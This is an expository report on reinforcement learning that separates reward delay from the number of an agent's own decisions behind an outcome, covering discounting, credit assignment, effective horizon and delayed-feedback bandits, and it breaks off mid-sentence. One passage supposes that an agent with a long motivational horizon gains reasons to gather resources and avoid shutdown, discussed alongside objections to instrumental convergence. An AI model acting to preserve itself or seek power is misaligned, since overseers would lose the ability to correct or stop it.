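# Reward delay and the number of an agent's own actions behind an outcome

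## What the distinction is and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act and then scoring the results. Sometimes the score is available at once, and sometimes the trainers have to wait for a result in the world, such as a vote, a harvest or a set of accounts. Researchers often say that these slower tasks have a "long horizon", but the term covers two different cases. A result can be late because the program acted once and events then took time to unfold, or because the program kept acting throughout. The difference matters both for how hard the training is and for what kind of system it produces.

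Two programs each receive a score after three weeks. One is a forecaster. On 1 March it gives a 70 percent chance that a certain bill will pass by 22 March, and on the 22nd it is scored for accuracy. The other runs a grocery. Each morning for 21 days it checks the shelves and the bank balance and places an order, and on the last evening its profit becomes its score. The delay is the same, but the forecaster made one decision and the grocer made 21. The grocer's decisions also affected each other, since money spent on lettuce on day 3 was not available for milk on day 4.

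### The vocabulary

In standard terms, the program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. A reward is a number the agent receives after it acts. A reward is outcome-based if it depends on what happened after the action, rather than on somebody's judgement of the action itself. The grocer's profit is an outcome-based reward, but a mark that a human reader gives the forecaster on 1 March for sound reasoning is not, because the reader gives it before anyone knows how the vote went.

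A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions with high rewards become more likely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible chance outcomes.

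An episode is one run of the task, from a starting point to an end after which things begin afresh. Trainers have some choice over where it starts and ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives a game of chess and a single conversation with a user as natural choices. He uses a separate term, the incentivized episode, for the span of time over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions, and he warns that this span may not match the episode the trainers chose.

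The simplest learning problem of this kind is the one-step bandit, or contextual bandit. The agent sees a situation x, takes one action a and receives a reward r(x, a). It then sees a new situation, which does not depend on that action. The best policy therefore picks the action with the highest expected reward in each situation. The forecaster faces a one-step bandit. The definition does not restrict how long the reward takes to arrive, so the delay could be three seconds or three weeks.

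The grocer's problem is a sequential decision problem, and the usual model for these is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s. ("Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that is relevant to the future.) The grocer's state would include the cash, the stock and the date. Each morning is a decision point, a moment when the agent chooses an action. *Delayed Reward* (Kaelbling, 1996) describes such an environment as a network of bandit problems in which the agent must consider the next state as well as the immediate reward. The grocer's decisions are also coupled, meaning that the best choice at one depends on what the agent chooses at another. For example, doubling Friday's strawberry order is a good idea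 only if the grocer orders few strawberries on Saturday.

Rewards that arrive over many steps have to be added up somehow. The sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the action following that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. The grocer's only reward comes after the 21st order, so on the first morning it has a weight of γ²⁰, which is about 0.82 if γ is 0.99 and about 0.12 if γ is 0.9. The forecaster's reward has a weight of 1 whatever γ is, because it comes right after the only action. In this standard form, the discount depends on the number of steps, and it depends on the number of days only if whoever sets up the problem makes each day a step.

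Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome from experience. In their example, an agent can take either of two actions in every state. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a certain square and 0 if it doesn't, and the first action alone determines which. If the agent picks its actions by tossing a coin, its expected return is 0.5 at the start, 1 after the good first action and 0 after the bad one. A common measure of credit, the advantage, is the expected return after taking an action minus the expected return beforehand, so the good first action scores +0.5 and the bad one −0.5. Every later action scores 0 because it doesn't change the outcome. The causal chain length, which is the number of the agent's own decisions that change the outcome, is therefore one,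 however many actions the agent takes.

The grocer's chain is probably much longer, though how much longer is hard to tell by looking. Decisions made by suppliers and shoppers don't count towards its length. The forecaster takes only one action, so that action gets all the credit. That doesn't make the reward easy to learn from, because any single score reflects both judgement and luck. Even when a forecast of 70 percent is exactly right, the bill will fail three times in ten.

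### Waiting time against number of actions

Wall-clock delay is the real time between an action and the reward that training credits to it. Combining this delay with the number of actions gives four cases.

| | One action | Many actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Short wait** | A user's rating of one chatbot reply | A simulated board game, with a score for the final result |
| **Long wait** | A forecast that a real event settles weeks later | A business that the agent runs for a quarter, with a score when the accounts close |

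The board game is the case that people forget. A game of chess can easily run to forty moves a side, and a computer playing against itself may finish it in seconds. A trainer who looked only at the clock would call this an easy, immediate sort of reward. But the program still has to find out which of its forty moves won or lost the game, and the speed of the computer does nothing to shorten that list. The forecast is the reverse case, with plenty of waiting and hardly any list. (The rating is the odd one out in another respect, since it is a judgement of the reply and so not an outcome-based reward.)

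Each action also has its own delay. The reward for the grocer's first order comes three weeks later and the reward for the last one comes that evening, although the same bookkeeper gives both orders the same number.

Simulation can shorten a task's delay without changing how many decisions it involves, which moves the task to the other row but keeps it in the same column. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put language models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 mornings. A model can make up to 60 tool calls each morning, or up to 5,400 in total, and receives a single grade after the last day. Nobody had to wait a real quarter for that grade, so the task belongs with the board game in elapsed time but with a real wholesaler in number of decisions.

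### What counts as one action

The columns of the table depend on the choice of what counts as an action. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a long reply has thousands of tokens. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes the learning problem both as a contextual bandit, in which the whole reply is a single action, and as a Markov decision process, in which each token is an action.

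*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the token version. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and each step adds one more token. The reward is zero until the model produces the token that ends the reply, and that step receives the whole score, with no discounting. This description moves the chatbot's rating from the left column of the table to the right, even though the chatbot, the user and the rating are unchanged.

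From here on, this report counts one reply or one tool call (a request to an outside program, such as a search engine) as one action unless a passage names another unit. It doesn't count each token separately because nothing new reaches the model from outside between two tokens of the same reply. New information usually does arrive after a tool call or a finished reply, such as search results, a customer's answer or the next morning's stock count. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) draws a similar line. It treats training on single replies to single prompts as a decision problem with a horizon of one step, and it reserves longer horizons for agents that act repeatedly while their situation changes.

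This convention hides any planning within a reply. There is some reason to expect such planning because, as Carlsmith notes, training pushes a language model to work on later tokens as well as the next one. It would therefore be wrong to treat a single token as the episode and conclude that the model has no incentive to look further ahead.

It also complicates some cases that seem simple. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a live forecasting system, the model must run at least one web search before it gives a probability, so each forecast takes at least two actions. These actions all come before the wait for the outcome, and the wait contains no intervening action, which is an action that the agent takes after the one in question and before the outcome settles. *Future-as-Label* (2026) builds on a related feature of forecasting, that the events resolve independently of the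 model. The model's actions affect its score but not the event. One event can still involve several scored decisions, as in *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecaster on several dates of the same event and scores it at each date.

The convention can also lower the count. If the grocery program writes an ordering rule on day 1 and leaves it to run, the program has taken one action, although 21 orders follow. This seems right, since the program chose once, but we can infer little from a count of one about how far an action's effects reach.

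### Three questions inside "long horizon"

With the terms in place, "long horizon" turns out to cover three separate questions:

1. How late is the reward?
2. How many of the agent's own decisions produced it?
3. How far ahead does the trained model care?

Timestamps show how late a reward arrives. The number of the agent's decisions behind an outcome is harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently on day 3 or day 12, which a log of its actual choices doesn't show. How far ahead a model cares is harder still to measure. Here, a model "cares" about an outcome only in the sense that it acts to bring it about, and its motivational horizon is how far into the future such outcomes lie. This horizon is a property of the model that training produces, while the reward schedule and the discount factor are properties of the training itself. Someone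 could know both of those exactly and still not know which outcomes the model acts to bring about.

The answer to one of these questions can be large while the answer to another is small. A trainer can wait three weeks to score a forecast and get a model whose only goal is to give accurate probabilities. A model that acts only once may have to weigh effects a year away, if the reward measures them. On Carlsmith's account, training in which the reward depends only on the next ten minutes could in principle give a model a goal with no time limit.

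The motivational horizon is a particular concern mostly because the means to an end take time to become useful. If the grocery program is motivated only by today's takings, a bigger credit line, a second warehouse or the owner's trust is of little use to it. If it is motivated by takings over the next five years, it has a reason to secure all of these before it needs them. It also has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't sell anything when it isn't running. The same applies to aims unrelated to money, because options and resources help with most things that somebody might want done later.

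This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence in 2012. Bostrom claimed that certain means raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad adds that a much stronger claim still is needed to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

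The objection seems correct, and it limits what anyone can infer from a long motivational horizon. Caring about later results gives a model a reason to gather means in advance, but whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it values and what options it has. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds a formal limit by proving that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the tendency to seek power doesn't predict what the agent will do. According to the paper, the prediction is likely to hold up better for agents with a real opportunity to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

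## How to measure delay and how to count the actions that matter

The discount factor γ normally applies per step, so how much a given wait is discounted in training depends on how long each step lasts.

Suppose a reward comes 21 days after an action and γ is 0.99. If the agent acts once a day, the reward comes 21 steps later and keeps 0.99²¹ of its value, or about 0.81. (The grocer's first order kept slightly more, 0.82, because the standard formula doesn't discount the reward of the first step.) If the agent acts once an hour, the reward comes 504 steps later and keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁴ of its value, or about 0.006. If the agent acts once and then does nothing, and its trainers backfill the reward (attach it to the stored record of the action once they know the outcome) without a discount, the action gets the full reward. The wait is three weeks in all three cases, but the hourly agent's first action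 gets almost no credit.

### Discounting by the step and by the clock

*Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of decision rules in biology, economics and machine learning, notes that researchers often read γ as the chance that the interaction continues after each step. On this reading, the daily agent runs a 1 percent risk each day that the interaction ends, and the hourly agent runs the same risk each hour. The hourly agent would then have about a 0.006 chance of lasting three weeks. That may be a sensible assumption about some environments, but it would be odd to adopt it just because someone changed how often a program checks its inbox.

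The usual repair is a semi-Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process in which the time between decisions can vary. An ordinary discrete-time process abstracts that timing away, as *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives the change in the mathematics. If an action takes N units of time, earns a reward R and leads to a state s′, then its value is the average of

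R + γᴺV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of being in state s′. The only new element is the exponent N. An ordinary process has a plain γ there, however long the action took. *About Time* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole run, multiplying the reward from a decision made at time t by γᵗ.

When time is continuous, a common choice is to multiply a reward that arrives after time t by e^(−αt), as *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020) notes in a study of emergency call centres. Here α is a rate per unit of time, and a discount factor of γ per unit of time corresponds to α = −ln γ. A factor of 0.99 per day is a rate of about 0.01 per day. The hourly agent would need a factor of about 0.9996 per hour to match this, and a reward three weeks away would then keep about 0.81 of its value for both agents.

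Designers don't always make this correction, and it isn't always clear that they should. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes both options for a controller that makes decisions at irregular intervals. The controller can discount for every small slice of time between two decisions, or apply one factor per decision however much time has passed. The paper finds little theory to guide the choice. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) uses the first option for an agent that decides how many frames of a running environment to spend on planning. According to the paper, counting each decision as one unit of time would understate the discount over long pauses.

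The same issue arises when engineers vary how often a controller acts. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained controllers for a simulated rocket-type engine with different intervals between actions. They describe the choice of interval as a trade-off between influencing fast local processes, such as the movement of a detonation wave, and influencing slow global ones. If the discount factor per action were fixed, changing the interval would also change how far ahead the controller looks in physical time, unless someone rescaled the factor.

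Trainers sometimes want to penalize each extra decision. *GEM* (2025), a set of practice environments for language-model agents, includes a game in which the model guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50 and is told whether the number is higher or lower. In training runs with smaller values of γ, the model took fewer turns and moved towards binary search, which needs about log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 guesses. The penalty from this discount depends on the number of guesses, so it would be the same whether each turn took a second or an hour.

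For an agent that acts only once, the choice matters much less, unless the action affects when its reward arrives. Discounting the forecaster's reward by the day would multiply it by 0.81 whatever probability the forecaster gave, so the same forecast would still be best. But if a salesperson can offer either a quick small contract or a slow large one, the discount helps determine which offer is better.

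### Two reasons a result comes late

Neither days nor steps show how many of the agent's actions mattered. All 504 of the hourly agent's actions may have shaped the result, or only the first may have. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish these possibilities. They define depth as the number of steps between a highly influential action and its outcome, and they give two reasons it might be large.

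One reason is that the action can't succeed without further actions. Their example is the key-to-door task, in which an agent must pick up a key early to open a door later. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the agent moves around a small grid in three phases. It can reach a key in the first, collect apples for small immediate rewards in the second and go to the door in the third. The final reward depends on whether it has the key. Picking up the key is worth little to an agent that won't later open the door, so the value of the early action depends on the later one.

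The other reason is that the result is merely observed late. The agent may take many actions in the meantime, but they don't significantly affect the outcome. The umbrella task is a pure case. It is a test problem from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a collection of small experiments that each target one ability. Only the first decision matters, like the choice of whether to take an umbrella when leaving home. A chain of distracting variables follows, and the experimenters vary its length from 1 to 100. Random rewards unrelated to the agent's actions also arrive along the way.

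The two tasks are hard for different reasons. In the umbrella task, the learner has to discover that almost everything it did was irrelevant. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that this conflicts with most credit assignment methods, which use recency as a heuristic and reinforce whatever the agent did shortly before the reward. In key-to-door, the learner has to get two things right together and may receive no reward for getting only one right.

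The forecaster from the first section fits neither description perfectly. Its result is observed late, but it takes no actions while waiting, so there are no irrelevant actions to ignore. Depth counts steps, so a three-week forecast has the same depth as a guess about a coin toss.

A number that distinguishes an umbrella task from a key-to-door task would be useful. Pignatelli and colleagues report that the field has no agreed way to diagnose delayed effects, though they mention one proposed measure.

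### Credit assignment length

That measure comes from Ni and colleagues, who look forward from each action instead of backward from the reward. They define credit assignment length as the number of steps before the better action starts to pay off. Suppose that the agent has reached some point in an episode and will follow a certain policy afterwards. Let a* be an action with the highest expected return from there, and let Gₙ(a) be the expected reward over the next n steps after action a. The length at that point is the smallest n for which

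Gₙ(a*) > Gₙ(a′) for every action a′ that isn't among the best.

A policy's length is the largest length at any point the policy reaches, and a task's length is the smallest length among its optimal policies. If a good action earns a reward immediately and a bad one earns nothing, the length is 1. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode of T steps, the length is T, because no first action looks better than another until the episode ends.

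A common family of learning algorithms passes information about rewards back one step at a time, and the credit assignment length is roughly the number of passes needed to reach the first action. Ni and colleagues also used this length to separate credit assignment from memory, which researchers had often tested together. In one of their mazes, the agent sees at the start which of two goals is right and has to remember it until the last junction. This requires a long memory, but the credit assignment length is 1 because every wrong move down the corridor is penalized immediately. In the other maze, the agent has to step left from the starting point to get the clue, and the benefit of doing so appears only at the end. Agents built on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, solved the first maze at lengths of up to 1,500 steps but failed at the second when the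 length reached 250.

But the measure gives the same answer for the umbrella task as for key-to-door. Ni and colleagues assign both the full episode length T, because in each an early choice earns its reward at the end. The definition depends only on when the benefit appears. It takes the agent's later behaviour as given, whether or not that behaviour affected the result. The measure does separate the forecaster, with a length of 1, from the grocer, with 21, but it would also give 21 to a grocer whose last 20 orders had no effect on profit.

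Ni and colleagues worked out the lengths by hand from task descriptions, and they say that writing a program to calculate them for any given task remains an open challenge.

### Effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) began by asking why reinforcement learning works on long tasks. An agent that chooses among A actions at each of T steps has Aᵀ possible sequences. If only one of them earns a reward, the agent may need to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding it. Yet standard algorithms often learn such tasks without trouble.

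To find out why, they assembled a dataset called BRIDGE, which contains 155 environments from Atari games, another set of video games and small grid worlds. A program listed every state of each environment, so they could calculate values exactly instead of estimating them. They then calculated how well each action would do if the agent acted at random from then on. In about two thirds of the environments, always taking the action that scored best was optimal. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and in 15 of the 51 without it.

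This result is surprising because random play is very far from expert play. It makes more sense for a game where a good move leaves the player better off even if they blunder afterward. Continuing at random gives a poor estimate of how high the final score could be, but a good enough estimate of which move is better.

The effective horizon extends the idea to environments where looking one step ahead isn't enough. Imagine an algorithm that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with m runs of random actions to the end of the episode and averages the results. It then keeps the first action of the best sequence, moves on one step and repeats. For each k, let mₖ be the smallest number of random runs that gives at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. The effective horizon is

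H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + log_A mₖ

The logarithm puts the random runs and the steps of lookahead into the same unit. With three actions, 81 random runs require as much experience as four more steps of lookahead, because 3⁴ = 81. Looking two steps ahead with 81 runs per sequence therefore gives H = 2 + 4 = 6. The algorithm needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience in total, so a small H greatly reduces the experience needed. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues put H at no more than 10.2. PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, solved it in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst case for a game of that size is about 10²⁵ steps.

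Late rewards needn't lengthen the effective horizon, H. Suppose every optimal action earns a point immediately and other actions earn nothing. H is then small and barely depends on the length of the episode, T. If the trainers hold back all the points until the end, H stays the same because each run's total is unchanged, but the credit assignment length rises from 1 to T.

This depends on letting the random runs continue to the end. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents, constructs an example in which an agent that looks only k steps ahead repeatedly chooses between a good action and a decoy. Both are followed by k steps without reward, and only the good action leads to a reward on the next step. The agent rates the two equally every time because the reward comes just after the steps it considers. Nothing it does after choosing affects the reward, so a single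 random run to the end would have revealed the difference.

On BRIDGE, the amount of experience predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO actually needed, and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. The best of the older measures reached 0.69 and 0.58. The effective horizon did less well at predicting how much learning would speed up when the researchers added intermediate rewards to grid worlds. The correlations were 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is some evidence that the measure captures the effect, though the fit is not close.

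The first paper covered only environments without randomness. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to BRIDGE by making the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of the environments, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95 percent of the best possible return. They also built a learning algorithm on this principle, which succeeded in 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and in none that both failed to solve.

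All of this evidence comes from games small enough for a computer to list every state, which nobody can do for a business or a conversation. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) takes a similar approach with a language model, training it using estimates of a uniformly random policy's value. But the actions in that paper are tokens within a reply, so it offers little guidance about agents that act over weeks.

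### Two tests for later actions

A short effective horizon means that the first good move is easy to find. It doesn't show whether the agent's decisions depend on one another. Two tests, proposed here and not taken from the literature, address that more directly:

1. If the agent had taken a different later action, would the outcome have changed?
2. Would the different later action have changed which earlier action was best?

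A later action that fails the first test isn't part of the causal chain. In the umbrella task, every action after the first decision fails it. An action that fails the first test also fails the second, because an action that doesn't affect the outcome can't affect which choice leads to the best outcome. A later action that passes both tests is coupled to the earlier one.

In the intermediate case, several actions affect the outcome, but their effects simply add up. Suppose an agent writes to 21 different customers, one a day, and its reward is the total number of sales after three weeks. A better message on day 12 would raise the total, so that action passes the first test, but it has no bearing on which message was best for the customer on day 3. If the outcome is f(a) + g(b), where a is the early action and b the late one, then replacing a with a′ changes the outcome by f(a′) − f(a), which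 doesn't depend on b. The agent can therefore treat the job as 21 separate one-step problems, though the shared reward makes the effect of each message noisier to estimate.

Decisions whose effects add up can become coupled if the trainers change how they score the total. Suppose a safe message on day 3 brings one sale for certain, while a risky one has a 30 percent chance of bringing three sales and otherwise brings none. The risky message averages 0.9 sales, so if the score is the total, the safe one is better whatever happens later. Now suppose the agent scores 1 for reaching three sales and 0 for anything less. If its later messages bring two sales, the safe message guarantees a score of 1. If they bring none, only the risky message can reach three sales, with a 30 percent chance. The best choice on day 3 now depends on what the agent does afterwards, even though customers respond to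 each message as before.

*Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Long Horizon Rewards* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal model of decisions whose effects add up. The reward in each round depends on at most s of the agent's last h actions, and the agent isn't told which ones. The parameter h limits the delay, and s separately limits how many actions contribute. With h = 100 and s = 1, each reward comes from a single action up to 99 rounds earlier, which is a pure delay. Raising s to 40 lets up to 40 actions in the same window contribute to each reward.

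In symbols, the reward in round t is

rₜ = w₀v(aₜ) + w₁v(aₜ₋₁) + … + w₍ₕ₋₁₎v(aₜ₋ₕ₊₁) + noise

where v(a) is the quality of an action in the situation where the agent took it, and at most s of the weights w are above zero. An action's quality thus spreads over later rewards in fixed proportions, whatever the agent does next. Qin and colleagues point out that an agent that knew v could simply choose the action with the highest immediate value in every round, and this would also maximise its reward in the long run. It wouldn't even need to know the weights. The later actions in this model pass the first test wherever they contribute to the same reward, and they always fail the second.

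Learning v is still difficult because the agent sees only the mixture, but the bounds that Qin and colleagues prove on the reward lost while learning don't grow as a power of h. A long window is therefore much less of a problem than one might expect, provided the contributions add up.

The model's motivating example is an online school that recommends courses, where a learner's interest in a course depends on the combination of courses taken before. The model seems too limited for this example. If a statistics course is useful only to someone who has taken algebra, the value of recommending algebra depends on whether the school recommends statistics later, and a weighted sum can't represent that dependence.

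Key-to-door is also close to the boundary. If the agent gives up nothing to fetch the key, having the key is never worse than not having it, even if the agent won't reach the door. Changing the later action then turns a clear preference for the key into a tie but doesn't reverse it. If the agent has to give up an apple to fetch the key, changing the later action does reverse the preference. The agent should take the key if it will open the door and the apple if it won't. The table uses this second version.

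| Task | Does a later action change the outcome? | Does it change which earlier action is best? | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast scored after three weeks | There is no later action | No | 1 |
| Umbrella task | No | No | Full episode |
| Messages to 21 customers, scored on total sales | Yes | No | Full episode |
| Key-to-door, with an apple given up for the key | Yes | Yes | Full episode |

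Both tests require knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so a log of its actual choices isn't enough. In a simulator, a researcher can go back to day 12, change one order and run the rest again. In the real world, the best substitute is to vary the actions at random across many similar cases and see whether the effect of an early action depends on the later one. The work grows quickly with the number of decisions. An agent with 21 decisions has 210 pairs to check, and a pair can look independent when its effect appears only in combination with a third decision.

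### Two emails and a follow-up

The second test is connected to the effective horizon in only one direction. If the same early action is best whatever the agent does later, it is also best on average over random later actions, so looking one step ahead is enough to identify it, though the agent may need many random runs if the margin is small. If the best early action depends on what the agent does later, looking one step ahead may or may not be enough.

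Consider an agent that sells software by email. It sends an opening message, sends a follow-up a week later and learns a week after that whether the customer bought anything. It has two possible openings. Email A is a plain offer, and email B raises a technical question that the follow-up has to answer well. These are the invented chances of a sale:

| | Right follow-up | Wrong follow-up |
|---|---|---|
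| **Email A** | 10% | 10% |
| **Email B** | 30% | 2% |

The follow-up passes both tests. It changes the chance of a sale after email B, and it changes which opening email is better, because B does better than A with the right follow-up and worse with the wrong one. The best plan is to send B with the right follow-up.

How easily the agent finds this plan depends on how often it writes the right follow-up at the start. If a random follow-up is right one time in five, email B yields 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 percent. That is less than A's 10 percent, so an agent that judged the openings by their average results would choose A. If a random follow-up is right one time in two, B yields 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 percent, so the agent would choose B, learn which follow-up works and reach 30 percent. The two openings have equal averages when the follow-up is right two times in seven, or about 29 percent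 of the time.

Both cases have a two-week delay, two actions and the same credit assignment length, but they need different amounts of lookahead. When follow-ups are right half the time, the agent can pick the correct opening by looking one step ahead and leaving the follow-up to chance. When they are right one time in five, it has to look two steps ahead and try B with each follow-up separately. An ordinary trial of A against B would accurately measure how the openings perform with the follow-ups the agent writes now, but would be misleading about what the agent could achieve. The agent could also get stuck on A, because once it mostly sends A, it gets little practice at following up B.

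The starting rate needn't come from a uniformly random choice. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon for any starting policy, and they tested this by starting PPO from previously trained policies in 82 of the BRIDGE environments. A language model that has read many sales emails might choose the right follow-up half the time, even from a long list of mostly bad ones. It would then need less lookahead than an untrained model on the same task.

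With only two messages, the extra step of lookahead takes little computation. Suppose instead that email B needs nine right follow-ups in a row, each chosen from five options, and that any mistake lowers its chance of a sale to 2 percent. Only one of the 5⁹, or nearly two million, possible sequences works. With random follow-ups, B would lead to a sale barely more than 2 percent of the time. A model that already chose correctly nine times in ten would get all nine right about 39 percent of the time. With that model, B would lead to a sale about 12.8 percent of the time and would beat A on average results alone.

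## One action followed by a late reward

Suppose the sales agent sends each customer one email and learns three weeks later whether the customer bought anything. The wait slows training but doesn't change which email is best to send.

### The objective and its gradient

In a one-step problem, trainers want the policy with the highest average reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, a)]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the neural network. The situation x comes from the training data, the policy picks the action a, and E averages over situations, actions and luck. Trainers raise J by changing θ a little at a time in the direction of its gradient:

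∇J(θ) = E[r(x, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | x)]

The term π_θ(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation x, and ∇ log π_θ(a | x) is the change to the network that would make that action more likely. Training scales this change in proportion to the reward. Neither formula contains the time the reward arrived, so a sale that takes three weeks produces the same update for the email as one that takes three minutes.

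This holds only if every reward arrives and the trainers attach it to the right action without discounting it for being late. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) concludes much the same, that a late reward affects how well an agent does while it is learning but matters little for its final performance if the agent knows which action earned it. If the agent doesn't know, even single actions raise a credit assignment problem. One remedy Liotet describes is to repeat the same action for a while, so that most of the incoming rewards probably belong to it.

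Forecasting gives a simple example. Trainers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. If the true chance of the event is q, the average reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is highest when p = q. The best forecast for an event with a 70 percent chance is therefore 70 percent, whether the answer comes tomorrow or next year.

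In practice, many trainers of language models use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a push equal to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose it gives four different forecasts for an event with a true chance of 70 percent:

| Forecast | Push if the event happens | Push if it doesn't | Average push |
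|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

For any single outcome, a forecast of either 0 or 100 percent scores best, and 70 percent scores best only when averaged over many questions. The model therefore needs many questions to learn from, though the answers can come late.

Standard GRPO also divides each push by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With these numbers, 80 percent would become the most favoured forecast, receiving an average push of 0.42 compared with 0.29 for the correct one. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found this kind of overconfidence in a model they trained on prediction questions. Before they added other safeguards, 39.3 percent of its forecasts fell in the lowest or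 highest tenth of the scale. When they dropped the division, the share was 7.9 percent. The formula changed what the model learned, and it would have done so however long the wait for the reward.

### What the wait costs

Delay does cost something while the agent is learning. Bandit theorists measure this as regret, which is the reward an agent misses compared with always taking the best action. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, had web advertising in mind, where a program has to choose ads for new users before it knows whether earlier users clicked. If each action's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution, they prove that

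E[Rₙ] ≤ E[Rₙ without delay] + Σᵢ Δᵢ E[G*ᵢ]

Rₙ is the regret after n rounds. Δᵢ is how much less action i earns on average than the best action. G*ᵢ is the largest number of action i's rewards outstanding at any one time. The sum runs over all K actions.

Their method takes an ordinary bandit algorithm and adds a queue of incoming rewards for each action. When the algorithm picks an action that has a reward in its queue, it gets that reward immediately. When the queue is empty, the program pauses the algorithm and keeps taking that action until a reward for it arrives. The algorithm therefore runs as if rewards were never delayed, and the extra regret comes from the repeated actions.

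Suppose the sales agent writes to 100 customers a day and has two emails, one that sells to 15 percent of customers and one that sells to 10 percent. With a three-week delay, the agent is waiting for at most 2,100 results at any time, so it loses at most 0.05 × 2,100 = 105 sales to the delay. This limit is the same whether the agent works for one year or for ten.

Delay does more harm if results can change arbitrarily over time, which theorists call the adversarial case. Here, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm, and each copy waits for its own reward before it acts again. If up to 21 rewards can be outstanding at once, the method needs 22 copies, and each learns from only a fraction of the rounds. When the regret bound without delay grows with √n, this delay multiplies the bound by √22, or about 4.7.

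Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, tightened these results. For fixed distributions, their bound is, up to a constant factor,

Σᵢ (log T / Δᵢ) + (σ_max / K) Σᵢ Δᵢ

where T is the number of rounds, σ_max is the largest number of rewards outstanding at once across all actions, and both sums cover the actions that are worse than the best one. The first part is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the cost of delay. The cost of delay is smaller by a factor of K than in the earlier bound. With ten emails, nine of which sell 5 points less than the best, and 2,100 results outstanding, it falls from 945 sales to about 95, ignoring constants. This is because an agent that spreads its emails evenly while it waits has only about a tenth of the outstanding results riding on each one. The new bound also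 matches a known lower limit for constant delays, so there is little room for further improvement.

In the adversarial case, the same algorithm has a regret of about √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) obtains the same √D term, up to logarithmic factors, for agents that choose from a continuous range of options, such as prices, where similar options earn similar rewards.

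These bounds don't apply directly to a language model, because it doesn't choose from a short list of actions, but its trainers face a similar problem. If they wait for each batch of results before starting the next, a three-week delay allows only 17 rounds of learning a year. The forecaster in *Future-as-Label* was trained on 5,120 questions in batches of 32, which took 160 updates. At one update a week, that would take just over three years.

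The alternative is to start new batches while the old results are still outstanding. The rewards then belong to actions that an older version of the policy chose. Trainers can correct for this by weighting each record by

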